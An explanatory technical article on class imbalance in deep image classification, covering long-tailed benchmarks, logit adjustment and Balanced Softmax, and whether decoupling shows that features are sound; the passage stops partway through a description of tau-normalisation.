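# Class imbalance and feature learning: what re-balancing and decoupling correct and what they leave

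## What is long-tailed learning, and where can bias against rare classes sit?

Long-tailed learning is the part of machine learning that deals with training sets in which a few classes have very many examples and many classes have very few. The aim is a model that recognises all the classes about equally well. Such data arise wherever people collect examples as they come. A collection of wildlife photographs, for instance, will have more pictures of common birds than of rare beetles. A plot of class sizes from largest to smallest drops steeply and then continues in a long, low tail. Classes with many training examples are called head classes, and those with few are called tail classes.

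In *Deep Long-Tailed Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2021), class $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples. Its frequency, $\pi_k = n_k/n$, estimates the class prior $P(y)$, which is how often each class occurs. The imbalance factor is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from image classification, and most of that comes from four datasets. The counts below come from the survey and from a comparison in *Use Your Head* (Perrett, Sinha and colleagues, 2023).

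| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Largest class | Smallest class | Imbalance factor | Classes with 20 images or fewer | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 1,280 | 5 | 256 | 14% | 50,000 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 4,980 | 5 | 996 | 19% | 36,500 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 40% | 24,426 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | about 10,800 | 500 | 5 | 100 | 30% | 10,000 |

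Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, made ImageNet-LT (objects) and Places-LT (scenes) by sampling from much larger datasets so that the class sizes follow a Pareto distribution. *A Simple Long-Tailed Recognition Baseline via Vision-Language Model* (2021) describes how CIFAR-100-LT starts from 500 small images of each class and shrinks the classes along an exponential curve. CIFAR-100-LT comes in several degrees of imbalance, and the table shows the version with imbalance factor 100. (The survey lists 50,000 training images for it, the size of the balanced original.) Of these datasets, only iNaturalist 2018 has a natural long tail, because it consists of photographs of plants and animals in the wild and some species are rare.

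The images discarded to make the three artificial benchmarks still exist, so a researcher can train the same network on balanced data and see how much the imbalance hurt its performance. Researchers can't make this comparison for the rare species in iNaturalist.

### Backbone, features, classifier

An image classifier of the usual kind has two parts. The backbone is a deep network that turns an image $x$ into a vector $z = f(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the backbone's adjustable weights. The entries of $z$ are the features, and the literature also calls the whole vector the representation. The classifier is the final layer. It is linear, and it computes one score per class,

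$$g(z) = W^\top z + b,$$

and the class with the highest score is the prediction. These scores are the logits. Geometrically, the backbone places every image as a point in a space, and the classifier cuts that space into regions with flat boundaries.

Standard training adjusts both parts together. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the cross-entropy loss for an image is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. An optimiser then changes $W$, $b$ and $\theta$ step by step to lower the average loss over the training images.

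Each image counts once in that average, so a class counts in proportion to its size. *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (Sharma, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that in ImageNet-LT, the 391 classes with at least 100 images hold 89,293 images in total, and the 136 classes with fewer than 20 hold 1,643. The first group therefore makes up about 77% of the average, and the second about 1.4%. The same loss trains both parts of the network, so the skew can affect both.

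### Why the test set is balanced

Overall accuracy on a test set with the same class proportions as the training set would hide nearly all of the damage to rare classes. Weiss's *Mining with Rarity* (2004) gives the example of two classes in the ratio 90 to 10, where performance on the common class counts nine times as much as performance on the rare one. The benchmarks therefore test on the same number of images from every class (50 per class for ImageNet-LT, 100 for Places-LT) and report accuracy both overall and for three groups of classes. The Many group has more than 100 training images per class, Medium has 20 to 100, and Few has under 20. Papers differ by an image or so on these boundaries.

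*Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that a ResNeXt-50, a standard convolutional network, reaches 44.4% accuracy on ImageNet-LT with ordinary joint training. Its accuracy is 65.9% on the Many classes, 37.5% on Medium and 7.7% on Few. If these three figures were weighted by each group's share of the training images, the overall score would be around 59%, and getting every Few image wrong would lower it by about a tenth of a point.

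Even on a balanced test set, overall accuracy can hide opposite changes in common and rare classes. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, retrained only the final layer of a network on CIFAR-100-LT. Overall accuracy rose only from 40.7% to 41.1%, but accuracy on the Few classes rose from 19.9% to 25.1% and accuracy on the Many classes fell from 61.9% to 57.2%.

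### Two places for the bias

A low score on a rare class is hard to interpret, as an example from wildlife monitoring shows. *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (2026) tests species recognition on photographs from North American camera traps. Accuracy on two of the rarer classes, horse (63 images) and wild turkey (148), falls to roughly 0% on a second test set, which the paper uses to reduce the biases of the original data. The best model already includes adjustments for the long tail, yet it labels horses mainly as red deer or domestic cows whenever the full body is out of view.

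The model may default to common animals when the evidence is weak, or 63 pictures may have been too few for the network to learn what part of a horse looks like. The paper points to both explanations. The second test set also looks very different from the training photographs, which makes the cause even harder to identify.

In the first explanation, the bias is in the decision rule. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given an image is proportional to $P(x|y)\,P(y)$, where $P(x|y)$ is the class-conditional distribution, which describes what examples of a class look like, and $P(y)$ is the class prior. A network that fits long-tailed data well therefore favors common classes, which is wrong for a balanced test set. The features may separate horses from deer well even though the boundary between them is in the wrong place. The natural fix is prior correction, meaning any change that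 makes the model act as if all classes were equally common.

In the second explanation, the bias is in the features. The backbone gives horses and deer overlapping features, so no flat boundary can separate them.

This second possibility is fairly new. Older computer vision relied on hand-crafted features, which engineers designed without reference to how many examples each class had, so imbalance could bias only the classification step. Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues (2024) make this point in *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* and add that deep networks, which learn their features from the same skewed data, tend to become class-biased in feature extraction too. Measuring that bias, and testing whether the usual remedies reduce it, requires a definition that an experiment can check.

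Feature-space bias means that the features separate tail classes, on new data, less well than features from balanced training would separate the same classes. To put a number on it, freeze a backbone $f$, fit a new classifier on plentiful balanced data, and let $A(f,c)$ be the accuracy on new images of class $c$. This is the oracle classifier test ("oracle" because plentiful balanced data are exactly what a practitioner lacks). Then

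$$B(c) = A(f_{\text{balanced}}, c) - A(f_{\text{long-tailed}}, c),$$

and a tail class suffers from feature-space bias if $B(c)$ is clearly above zero.

The definition requires a fresh classifier so that a badly placed boundary is not mistaken for bad features. It requires new images because a network can cluster the five training images of a class tightly and still scatter all of the class's other images. It compares results for the same class because some classes would be hard to recognise under any training.

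Published measurements often lack a comparison with balanced training. *Mixture of Balanced Information Bottlenecks for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) scores features on the CIFAR-100-LT test set with a ratio that is low when images of the same class lie close together and different classes lie far apart. A network trained with a prior-corrected loss gets 1.26 for Many, 1.30 for Medium and 1.48 for Few. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025) fits linear classifiers on frozen features from three earlier methods and reports gaps of 43.5 to 52.7 points between Many and Few. Both results are consistent with feature-space bias, but they compare different classes within one network, so they cannot show how the Few classes would have fared after balanced training.

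*OFBD* (2026) comes closer to the right comparison. It defines a class's background bias as the shift in the average feature of image backgrounds between long-tailed training and training on the full dataset. This is the same counterfactual, but a shift in the average does not necessarily make a class harder to separate. *OFBD* also derives the larger shift for tail classes by assuming that they have larger differences in background.

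### Imbalance, scarcity and difficulty

The term "rare class" conflates three properties that can vary independently. Imbalance means that classes have different numbers of examples. Scarcity means that a class has few examples in absolute terms. Class difficulty is how hard a class is to learn from a given number of examples.

Weiss distinguished the first two with an example. A class that makes up 1% of a thousand records has ten examples, while a class that makes up 1% of ten million has a hundred thousand. Both are equally rare relative to the rest of their dataset, but only the first is short of data. Similarly, the camera-trap turkeys are rare within their dataset, but their 148 training images would put them in the Many group of ImageNet-LT.

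*Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets* (Japkowicz, 2000) varied all three properties separately. Japkowicz built 125 artificial tasks in which a small neural network assigned points on a line to one of two classes. The classes occupied alternating intervals, and more intervals made the task harder. When a single boundary sufficed, no degree of imbalance did noticeable harm. Imbalance did more harm as the number of intervals rose, until the network struggled even with balanced data. The size of the training set did not seem to affect the gap between balanced and imbalanced error, so she concluded that imbalance is a relative problem, though she noted that too small a class is harmful in its own right. The results varied considerably between runs, and points on a line leave little room for learning features, so the experiment is better evidence for treating the three properties as distinct than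 for how they combine in a deep network.

*A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) describes a two-class problem along much the same axes: the ratio of the class priors, the number of samples per input dimension, and the distance between the class means relative to the spread of the classes.

The imbalance factor captures only the first of these, and does so imperfectly. Perrett and colleagues built four versions of a video dataset with the same imbalance factor (500) and total size, varying only the number of tail classes. Overall accuracy fell by up to 9% as the tail grew. *LT-Soups* (Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues, 2025) varied the ratio of head classes to tail classes on CIFAR-100 and found that the best training method changed with the ratio.

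Perrett and colleagues also added a fixed number of videos to every class, and the Few classes gained by far the most. Adding videos reduces imbalance as well as scarcity, so the gain may come from either or both. For example, adding 20 videos to classes of 5 and 2,500 cuts the imbalance factor from 500 to about 101.

A class's difficulty is also easy to confuse with its number of examples. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) distinguishes data imbalance from hardness imbalance, which can exist even when every class has the same number of examples. *Beyond Static Costs* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10-LT, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100-LT, the classes with the most uncertain predictions during training ended with the lowest accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.94). It interprets this uncertainty as intrinsic difficulty, independent of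 a class's place in the tail, with airplane and car as easy classes and dog and horse as hard ones. However, the usual recipe for CIFAR-10-LT shrinks the classes in label order, which makes airplane and car the two largest. Uncertainty measured during imbalanced training therefore probably reflects both difficulty and class size.

Imbalance and scarcity can each harm both the features and the decision rule. Unequal class counts skew the updates that shape the backbone, and five examples are a poor guide to where a boundary should go, however good the features. Sharma and colleagues draw a sharper division, in which relative imbalance biases the boundaries and scarcity leaves features that miss unseen varieties of a class. They trained a separate expert network for each of the Many, Medium and Few groups, starting from a shared backbone, and told the system which expert to use for each test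 image. Medium and Few accuracy rose to the level of Many, and they concluded that imbalance is the worse problem. But the hint also makes the task easier, because the system then has to distinguish a Few class from only 135 other classes instead of 999.

The balanced baseline determines which of these causes $B(c)$ reflects. Full ImageNet has roughly 1,280 images per class, so a comparison with it includes all the effects of extra data. Spreading ImageNet-LT's 115,846 images evenly gives about 116 per class, which keeps the total fixed but still adds examples to the tail classes. Isolating imbalance would require keeping the tail classes unchanged and cutting the head classes to the same size.

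### What the standard remedies change

Four families of methods dominate the field.

- Re-sampling shows the network images from rare classes more often. If every ImageNet-LT class gets an equal share, an image from a five-image class appears 256 times as often as one from the largest class.
- Re-weighting multiplies the loss on tail-class images by a larger factor.
- Logit adjustment offsets the logits according to the class prior, either inside the training loss (where it is also known as Balanced Softmax) or after training.
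- Decoupling trains the backbone first, then freezes it and re-balances only the classifier.

Neither an offset applied after training nor the second stage of decoupling can change the features. The other methods act while the backbone is still learning, so they do change the features, though not necessarily for the better. When one of them raises the Few score, the gain could come from better representations or from shifted boundaries. Kang and colleagues raised this question in 2019. Terven and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in 2026 and recommend retraining the classifier alone as a control before crediting a more elaborate method. Decoupling also assumes that the bias lies mainly in the classifier, and Aminbeidokhti and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when people adapt large pretrained models.

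## What does correcting the class prior fix, and what does it leave?

The class prior enters a network's predictions through one term of Bayes' rule. Subtracting that term takes a line of code, and if the subtraction is exact, any remaining errors must have another cause.

### Deriving the correction

Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $y$ for an image $x$ as

$$P(y|x) = \frac{P(x|y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}.$$

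$P(x)$ is the same for every class, so after taking logarithms

$$\log P(y|x) = \log P(x|y) + \log P(y) + \text{(a term that all classes share)}.$$

Cross-entropy trains a network so that its logit for class $y$, $g_y(x)$, approximates $\log P(y|x)$ up to a term shared by all classes. By Bayes' rule, the logit therefore contains $\log P(y)$. In ImageNet-LT, whose imbalance factor is 256, this raises the largest class's logit by $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$ relative to the smallest's. When an image fits both classes equally well, an ideal network gives the larger one 256 times the probability.

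A balanced test set calls for removing that lead. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, take as their target the balanced error, which averages the error rates of the $K$ classes:

$$\text{BER} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y} P\big(\hat y(x) \neq y \,\big|\, y\big),$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class. The best rule for this target follows quickly. Each point $x$ that the rule assigns to class $y$ adds $P(x|y)/K$ to the balanced accuracy, so the rule should assign $x$ to whichever class has the largest $P(x|y)$. The prior plays no part. For a given image, $P(x|y)$ is proportional to $P(y|x)/P(y)$, which a trained network can supply:

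$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_y \big[\, g_y(x) - \log \pi_y \,\big],$$

with the class frequency $\pi_y$ standing in for $P(y)$. This is logit adjustment after training. As Menon and colleagues point out, statisticians have long used the same correction for samples with deliberately altered class proportions.

The second version moves the offset into the training loss. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, call it Balanced Softmax:

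$$\ell(x,y) = -\log \frac{\pi_y\, e^{g_y(x)}}{\sum_k \pi_k\, e^{g_k(x)}} = -\log \frac{e^{g_y(x)+\log \pi_y}}{\sum_k e^{g_k(x)+\log\pi_k}}.$$

They write the formula with class counts, which gives the same value because the total number of images cancels. The offset supplies the prior during training, so the logits no longer have to contain it. At test time the user drops the offset and picks the largest logit. During training, the logit for the smallest class in ImageNet-LT has to exceed the logit for the largest class by 5.5 before the loss treats the two as equally likely.

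Training $g$ with Balanced Softmax is the same as training $g + \log\pi$ with ordinary cross-entropy and subtracting $\log\pi$ afterwards. Menon and colleagues expect no difference between adjusting the loss and adjusting the logits after training when the training problem is convex, as it is for a linear classifier on fixed features. But a deep network can reach a different solution, because the offset changes the backbone's updates.

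### In what sense the correction is optimal

Both versions are Fisher consistent for balanced error, which means that minimising the loss also minimises the balanced error when data is unlimited and the model can represent any function.

Menon and colleagues prove this guarantee for a family of losses that includes ordinary re-weighting by inverse class frequency, so it can't explain why one of these methods works better than another in practice. The guarantee also applies in the limit of infinite data, while a tail class may have five images.

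Ren and colleagues also tried to justify the offset for finite data. They bounded the test error in terms of each class's size and its margin, meaning how far the training loss stays below a threshold. Choosing the margins that minimise this bound gave a loss with the form of Balanced Softmax, but with $n_y^{1/4}$ in place of $n_y$. An exponent of 1 worked best in their experiments, and they concluded that the bound may not be tight. The justification for the offset used in practice is therefore the Bayes argument.

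Menon and colleagues measured the following balanced errors, in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | No correction | Adjusted after training | Adjusted in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 27.2 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 61.6 | 58.2 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | 53.1 | 49.7 | 48.9 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 38.7 | 34.0 | 33.6 |

The corrections remove between 3.4 and 5.5 points of error, but most of the error remains. Some of it would remain after balanced training too, so the remainder does not measure feature-space bias, though it is large enough that this bias could be substantial.

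### When the boundary is the only problem

Suppose the features consist of a single number. For the common class this number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and for the rare class one with mean 2 and variance 1. The common class makes up 99% of the data. The difference between the two ideal logits is

$$g_{\text{rare}}(x) - g_{\text{common}}(x) = 2x - 2 - \ln 99.$$

The boundary lies where this equals zero, at $x = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 99 \approx 3.30$, well beyond the mean of the rare class. The rule therefore classifies only 9.7% of rare examples correctly, but 99.95% of common ones. On data with the training proportions, it is 99.05% accurate, barely better than always guessing the common class.

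Subtracting the log priors cancels the $\ln 99$ term and moves the boundary to $x = 1$, halfway between the means. Accuracy is then 84.1% on each class. This is the best possible rule for a balanced test set, and it leaves the features unchanged.

The correction has to happen exactly once. Subtracting the log priors after training with Balanced Softmax moves the boundary to −1.30, and now the common class has the 9.7% recall. Ren and colleagues found that combining Balanced Softmax with class-balanced sampling similarly over-corrects in favor of rare classes.

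The harm that the prior does depends on how well the features separate the classes. For two Gaussians with equal spread, Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué derive the error on the rare class. Leaving out their adjustment for high-dimensional data, it is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\ln \eta}{\Delta}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the means in standard deviations, $\eta$ is the ratio of the priors, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second term is the damage from the prior, and prior correction deletes it. At a ratio of 99 to 1 the formula gives:

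| Distance between means | Rare-class recall, uncorrected | Rare-class recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 80.3% | 97.7% |

Without correction, the classifier does fairly well on the rare class at a distance of 4 but almost never predicts it at a distance of 1. A large jump in accuracy after prior correction is therefore not evidence of good features. The jump in the first row is 69 points, four times the jump in the last row, yet almost a third of the rare examples are still misclassified.

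### When the boundary is already in the right place

The next example has four classes, again with unit variance. Two head classes have means at 0 and 4, and each makes up 49.5% of the data. Two tail classes have means at 100 and 101, and each makes up 0.5%.

Logit adjustment adds $-\ln 0.005 \approx 5.3$ to the logit of each tail class and $-\ln 0.495 \approx 0.7$ to the logit of each head class. This shifts the boundary between the head and tail classes from about 52.05 to 52, where there are almost no examples. The boundary between the two tail classes stays at 100.5 because both logits rise by the same amount. Accuracy is 69.1% on the tail classes before and after the adjustment, and 97.7% on the head classes.

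All the assumptions behind the correction hold in this example. The distributions are known exactly and are the same in training and testing, so 69.1% is the best any classifier could achieve with this feature. The 28.6-point gap between tail and head comes entirely from the overlap between the two tail distributions.

The failure of prior correction to help doesn't show why the tail classes overlap. If balanced training would have produced a feature that placed them 4 apart, the whole gap is feature-space bias in the sense of $B(c)$. If the two classes look so alike that balanced training would also have left them 1 apart, $B(c)$ is zero and the gap reflects class difficulty. Prior correction gives the same result in both cases.

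The example is extreme in that it has no confusion between head and tail classes, which is the kind of error the correction reduces. But the limitation is general, because adding a constant to a class's logit raises that logit equally for every image, so it can't change which images score higher for that class.

*Where Mixture Recognition Fails* (2026) illustrates this with models that identify the ingredients of a mixture from recordings of its smell. Subtracting the log-odds of each ingredient's frequency from its score made the second-ranked ingredient right more often, by 2.3 to 13.9 points depending on the model, but reduced accuracy for the top-ranked ingredient by more. The correction had moved the errors from rare ingredients to frequent ones. The main weakness was in how the models ranked recordings for a given ingredient. Mixtures containing strawberry received a higher strawberry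 score than mixtures without it only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. The correction could not fix this ranking because it shifts every recording's strawberry score by the same amount. Scarcity is not the only possible cause of the poor ranking, since the combinations tested were absent from the training data.

### What "the same $P(x|y)$" assumes

In real problems the class-conditional distributions $P(x|y)$ are unknown. The derivation requires that they be the same in training and testing, and that the network estimate them well.

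Jamal, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Class-Balanced Methods for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from a Domain Adaptation Perspective*, argue that the first requirement fails for tail classes. They start from the weight that each training example should have if the weighted training loss is to match the expected test loss:

$$\frac{P_{\text{test}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{train}}(x,y)} = \underbrace{\frac{P_{\text{test}}(y)}{P_{\text{train}}(y)}}_{\text{class weight}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P_{\text{test}}(x|y)}{P_{\text{train}}(x|y)}}_{\text{conditional weight}}.$$

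Class-balancing methods keep the first factor and set the second to one. Setting the second to one is reasonable for dogs, because a large collection of dog photographs covers most of what a dog can look like. The paper's counterexample is the king eider, an Arctic duck, because a handful of photographs can't cover most of what a king eider can look like.

Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), by contrast, consider the assumption safe in *Prior2Posterior*, reasoning that training and test sets generally differ only in the number of images per class. The two positions are compatible. If someone draws five photographs of king eiders at random from a large collection, and the test images are drawn the same way, the assumption holds for the sampling process. Yet all five photographs may show males on open water. Because a network learns from the photographs, it is hard to separate the assumption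 of equal distributions from the requirement of good estimation for a tail class.

Learned features make the mismatch worse because the backbone was fitted to the training images. Even when those images are a representative sample of the class, their features are not representative of the class's features.

Jamal and colleagues tried to learn the conditional weight. Their algorithm takes a trial training step, checks the result on a small balanced set held out from the training data, adjusts the weight of each image accordingly, and then takes the real step. This did better than class weights alone on the long-tailed benchmarks. But it can only redistribute weight among existing images, so if a class has five training images and all of them show males, reweighting can't add a female.

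Even when the features are good, logit adjustment needs calibrated outputs because it treats them as probabilities. In a calibrated network, for example, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. If the network in the two-class example is overconfident and doubles every difference between logits, subtracting the log priors cancels only half of the prior's effect. The boundary is then at 2.15 instead of 1, and recall for the rare class is 44% instead of 84%.

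For this reason Menon and colleagues subtract $\tau \log \pi_y$, where $\tau$ is a tunable factor. Compared with $\tau = 1$, the best $\tau$ reduced the balanced error on CIFAR-10-LT from 22.6% to 19.1%, but gained only 0.1 to 0.2 points on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist. Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found that networks trained with Balanced Softmax are poorly calibrated by default. They improved both calibration and accuracy with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) similarly notes that adjustment after training depends on the quality of the logits it starts from.

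### The ratio that stays in the loss

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, analyse Balanced Softmax without assuming equal class-conditional distributions. Their Proposition 3.1 states that if a model underestimates $P(x|y)$ for a class, the loss for that class is too low and the predictions lean towards other classes.

1. Write the training-set probability of class $y$ as the test-set probability times a ratio:

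$$P_{\text{train}}(y|x) = P_{\text{test}}(y|x) \cdot \frac{P_{\text{train}}(y|x)}{P_{\text{test}}(y|x)}.$$

2. Apply Bayes' rule to the top and bottom of the ratio. It splits into three factors:

$$\frac{P_{\text{train}}(y|x)}{P_{\text{test}}(y|x)} = \frac{P_{\text{train}}(x|y)}{P_{\text{test}}(x|y)} \cdot \frac{P_{\text{train}}(y)}{P_{\text{test}}(y)} \cdot \frac{P_{\text{test}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

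3. Normalise so that the probabilities of all classes add up to one. The last factor is the same for every class and cancels. So does $P_{\text{test}}(y)$, which is $1/K$ for every class on a balanced test set. Let $\zeta_y(x)$ stand for the first factor, the ratio of the training to the test class-conditional probability. What remains is

$$P_{\text{train}}(y|x) = \frac{P_{\text{test}}(y|x)\; P_{\text{train}}(y)\; \zeta_y(x)}{\sum_k P_{\text{test}}(k|x)\; P_{\text{train}}(k)\; \zeta_k(x)}.$$

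4. Let the softmax of the logits model $P_{\text{test}}(y|x)$, since that is what the user wants at test time. The loss becomes

$$\ell(x,y) = -\log \frac{\exp\big(g_y(x) + \log P_{\text{train}}(y) + \log \zeta_y(x)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(g_k(x) + \log P_{\text{train}}(k) + \log \zeta_k(x)\big)}.$$

If $\zeta$ equals one everywhere, this is Balanced Softmax. Otherwise $\log\zeta_y(x)$ stays in the loss. The usual correction after training is also incomplete in that case, because it omits the last term of the correct score, $g_y(x) - \log P_{\text{train}}(y) - \log\zeta_y(x)$.

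An example shows how large $\log\zeta$ can be. Suppose the features of a tail class's test images have a standard deviation of 1, but the network has mapped the training images to a tighter cluster with the same center and a standard deviation of 0.5. At the center, the training density is twice the test density, so $\log\zeta = 0.69$. Two units away, where some test images still lie, the training density is about 200 times lower than the test density, so $\log\zeta = -5.3$.

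Near the center, where the training images are, the model gives the class too high a probability. This makes the loss too low, so training does little to improve the class further. Farther out, a test image's score is too low by 5.3, which is nearly the whole offset between the largest and smallest classes of ImageNet-LT.

No function of the class counts can remove this term, because a count provides one number per class, whereas $\log \zeta_y(x)$ changes sign within a class. Two classes with five images each can also have very different ratios, depending on how typical those images are. Shi and colleagues consider estimating the ratio directly infeasible, because it requires knowing the test distribution of the classes with the least data.

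The proposition is an identity, so it shows that the term exists, but the term's size has to be measured by experiment. Shi and colleagues arrived at it after seeing such a mismatch between training and test features when they fine-tuned all the weights of a pretrained model. The failure it describes is different from the one in the four-class example, where $\zeta$ was exactly one and the tail classes still overlapped. A tail class can have overlapping features, training features that misrepresent its test features, or both, and prior correction fixes neither problem.

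### How far one number per class can go

If the missing term varies from image to image, a correction that also varies by image should recover some accuracy. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea. It begins with three hypothetical photographs and a network trained on many more images of cats than of leopards.

- A clear photograph of a leopard gets 56% for cat and 44% for leopard.
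- A distant leopard, partly hidden, gets 70% and 30%.
- A real cat gets 67% and 33%.

To classify the second photograph correctly, the leopard's offset must exceed the cat's by more than $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$. But any difference above $\ln(67/33) \approx 0.71$ misclassifies the real cat as a leopard, so no fixed offset gets all three right. The theorem generalizes this example, showing that fixed offsets must fail whenever the same two classes appear in two images with opposite correct answers and the network's scores favor the wrong class in the first image at least as strongly as they favor the right class in the second.

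They then compared two corrections on nine datasets. The first learns one offset per class from held-out data. The second adds a term that depends on how the highest-scoring classes compare on each image. Both reorder the network's ten highest-scoring classes, and the reported accuracies cover only images whose true class is among those ten.

| Dataset | No correction | Offset from class counts | Learned offset | Learned offset plus image-dependent term |
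|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 54.4 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 62.0 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 47.0 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| Places-LT | 44.7 | 44.5 | 45.1 | 45.5 |

On these three benchmarks, the image-dependent term adds only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fixed offset per class can correct most of the ranking errors. This overstates how much the offset corrects, since 38% of the ImageNet-LT images are still misclassified after every correction, even though the right answer is among ten candidates.

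Rearranging the scores can probably gain little more. The image-dependent term is a simple linear function of score gaps, ranks, class frequencies and the similarity between class labels, and it takes neither the image nor the features as input. If the backbone has lost the difference between two tail classes, the scores lack it too.

The term helped more on other datasets. On three text datasets, it added 0.8 to 1.8 points overall and 1.8 to 5.5 points on the rarer classes. On a set of rare-disease cases, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 85.6%, but only 32 cases were usable, and the correction used medical information about similar diseases that the original model lacked.

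### The prior that the network actually learned

So far the correction has used class frequencies as the prior. A network may have learned a different prior, in which case some of the error left after logit adjustment still comes from the prior, not from the features.

Bhat and colleagues estimate a network's effective prior by averaging its predicted probabilities over the training images:

$$P_{\text{model}}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_{\text{model}}(y|x_i).$$

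For a perfect model, the average predicted probability for a class equals the class frequency. The same holds for an imperfect model if the classifier has a bias term for each class and training reaches a minimum of the unpenalised loss, because the slope of the loss with respect to that bias is the difference between the average and the frequency. Real training penalises large weights and stops before it reaches a minimum, so the two can differ. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 200, Bhat and colleagues found that the network favoured head classes more strongly than their counts implied, and they suspect overfitting is the cause.

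Replacing the class frequencies with the effective prior gives a further gain, usually smaller than the gain from correcting with class frequencies. On the same dataset, accuracy is 43.4% without correction, 48.7% with class frequencies and 49.6% with the effective prior, so class frequencies account for about 85% of the total improvement.

The effective prior is also useful for networks that have already had some re-balancing, where subtracting the full class frequencies would correct for the prior twice. Using the effective prior raised the accuracy of cRT, the form of decoupling that retrains the classifier on class-balanced samples, from 49.63% to 50.09% on ImageNet-LT and from 71.22% to 72.55% on iNaturalist. Across six published methods on each of these two datasets, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 1.7 points. Some prior error therefore remains after re-balancing, and a fair test of the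 features has to remove it first, though on the large benchmarks it is small compared with the error left after the correction.

Yavari and Moallem (2026), in *Neural Prior Estimation*, estimate the class prior without using class counts. They attach a small module to the features, with one output per class. Each training image raises only the output for its own class, so frequent classes end up with larger outputs. In a simplified model with a penalty on large outputs, the output for a class with $N$ images grows like $\log N$, apart from a slower $\log\log N$ term. This makes the output a workable substitute for the log prior, and they subtract it from the logits in the usual way.

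The results are close to those of ordinary logit adjustment. On CIFAR-100-LT with imbalance factor 100, under a standard training recipe, accuracy was 39.1% with no correction, 42.6% with class counts, 42.5% with one module and 42.7% with sixteen. Yavari and Moallem did not test the method on ImageNet-LT or iNaturalist.

Their estimate is higher than the true class frequency for classes whose features are widely scattered and slightly lower for compact ones, so it reflects the geometry of the features as well as how often each class occurs. Subtracting an estimate that is too high penalises the scattered classes, which may be the ones that need help. More generally, a learned offset absorbs whatever raises or lowers a class's scores on average, including poor features, so a gain from it does not measure prior error alone.

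Bhat and colleagues also compared two networks whose effective priors had both been corrected. They took a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy and continued training with Balanced Softmax, updating only the classifier in one case and every layer in the other. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 200, the classifier-only version reached 81.1% and the fully updated version reached 85.8%. The classifier-only version was also about one point lower on ImageNet-LT and CIFAR-100-LT. Bhat and colleagues suspect that the first stage of training had clustered the tail classes too tightly. However, updating every layer also gives the optimiser much more freedom, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the original features.

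## Does the success of decoupling show that the features are sound?

If the bias against rare classes lay entirely in the classifier, fitting a new classifier to the existing features would remove it. Kang and colleagues tested this approach, called decoupling, on ImageNet-LT, Places-LT and iNaturalist 2018. Decoupling matched or beat most of the specialised methods of the time, and they concluded that imbalance "might not be an issue" for learning high-quality representations. Terven and colleagues credit the work with leading the field to stop assuming that every improvement requires re-balancing the whole network.

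### Four ways to rebuild the classifier

All four methods start from the same trained network. Let $z$ be the feature vector of an image and $w_c$ the classifier's weight vector for class $c$.

Classifier retraining (cRT) discards the old weights, starts again from random ones and trains them briefly with class-balanced sampling. Each draw picks one of the $K$ classes with equal probability and then an image from that class, so training minimises

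$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} -\log \frac{e^{w_c^\top z_i+b_c}}{\sum_k e^{w_k^\top z_i+b_k}}.$$

A class with five images now counts as much as a class with 1,280.

The nearest class mean method (NCM) needs no training. It averages the features of each class's training images and assigns a new image to the class whose average points in the most similar direction:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_c \frac{z^\top\mu_c}{\|z\|\,\|\mu_c\|}.$$

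Tau-normalisation keeps the direction of each old weight vector but changes its length:

$$\tilde w_c = \frac{w_c}{\|w_c\|^{\tau}}.$$

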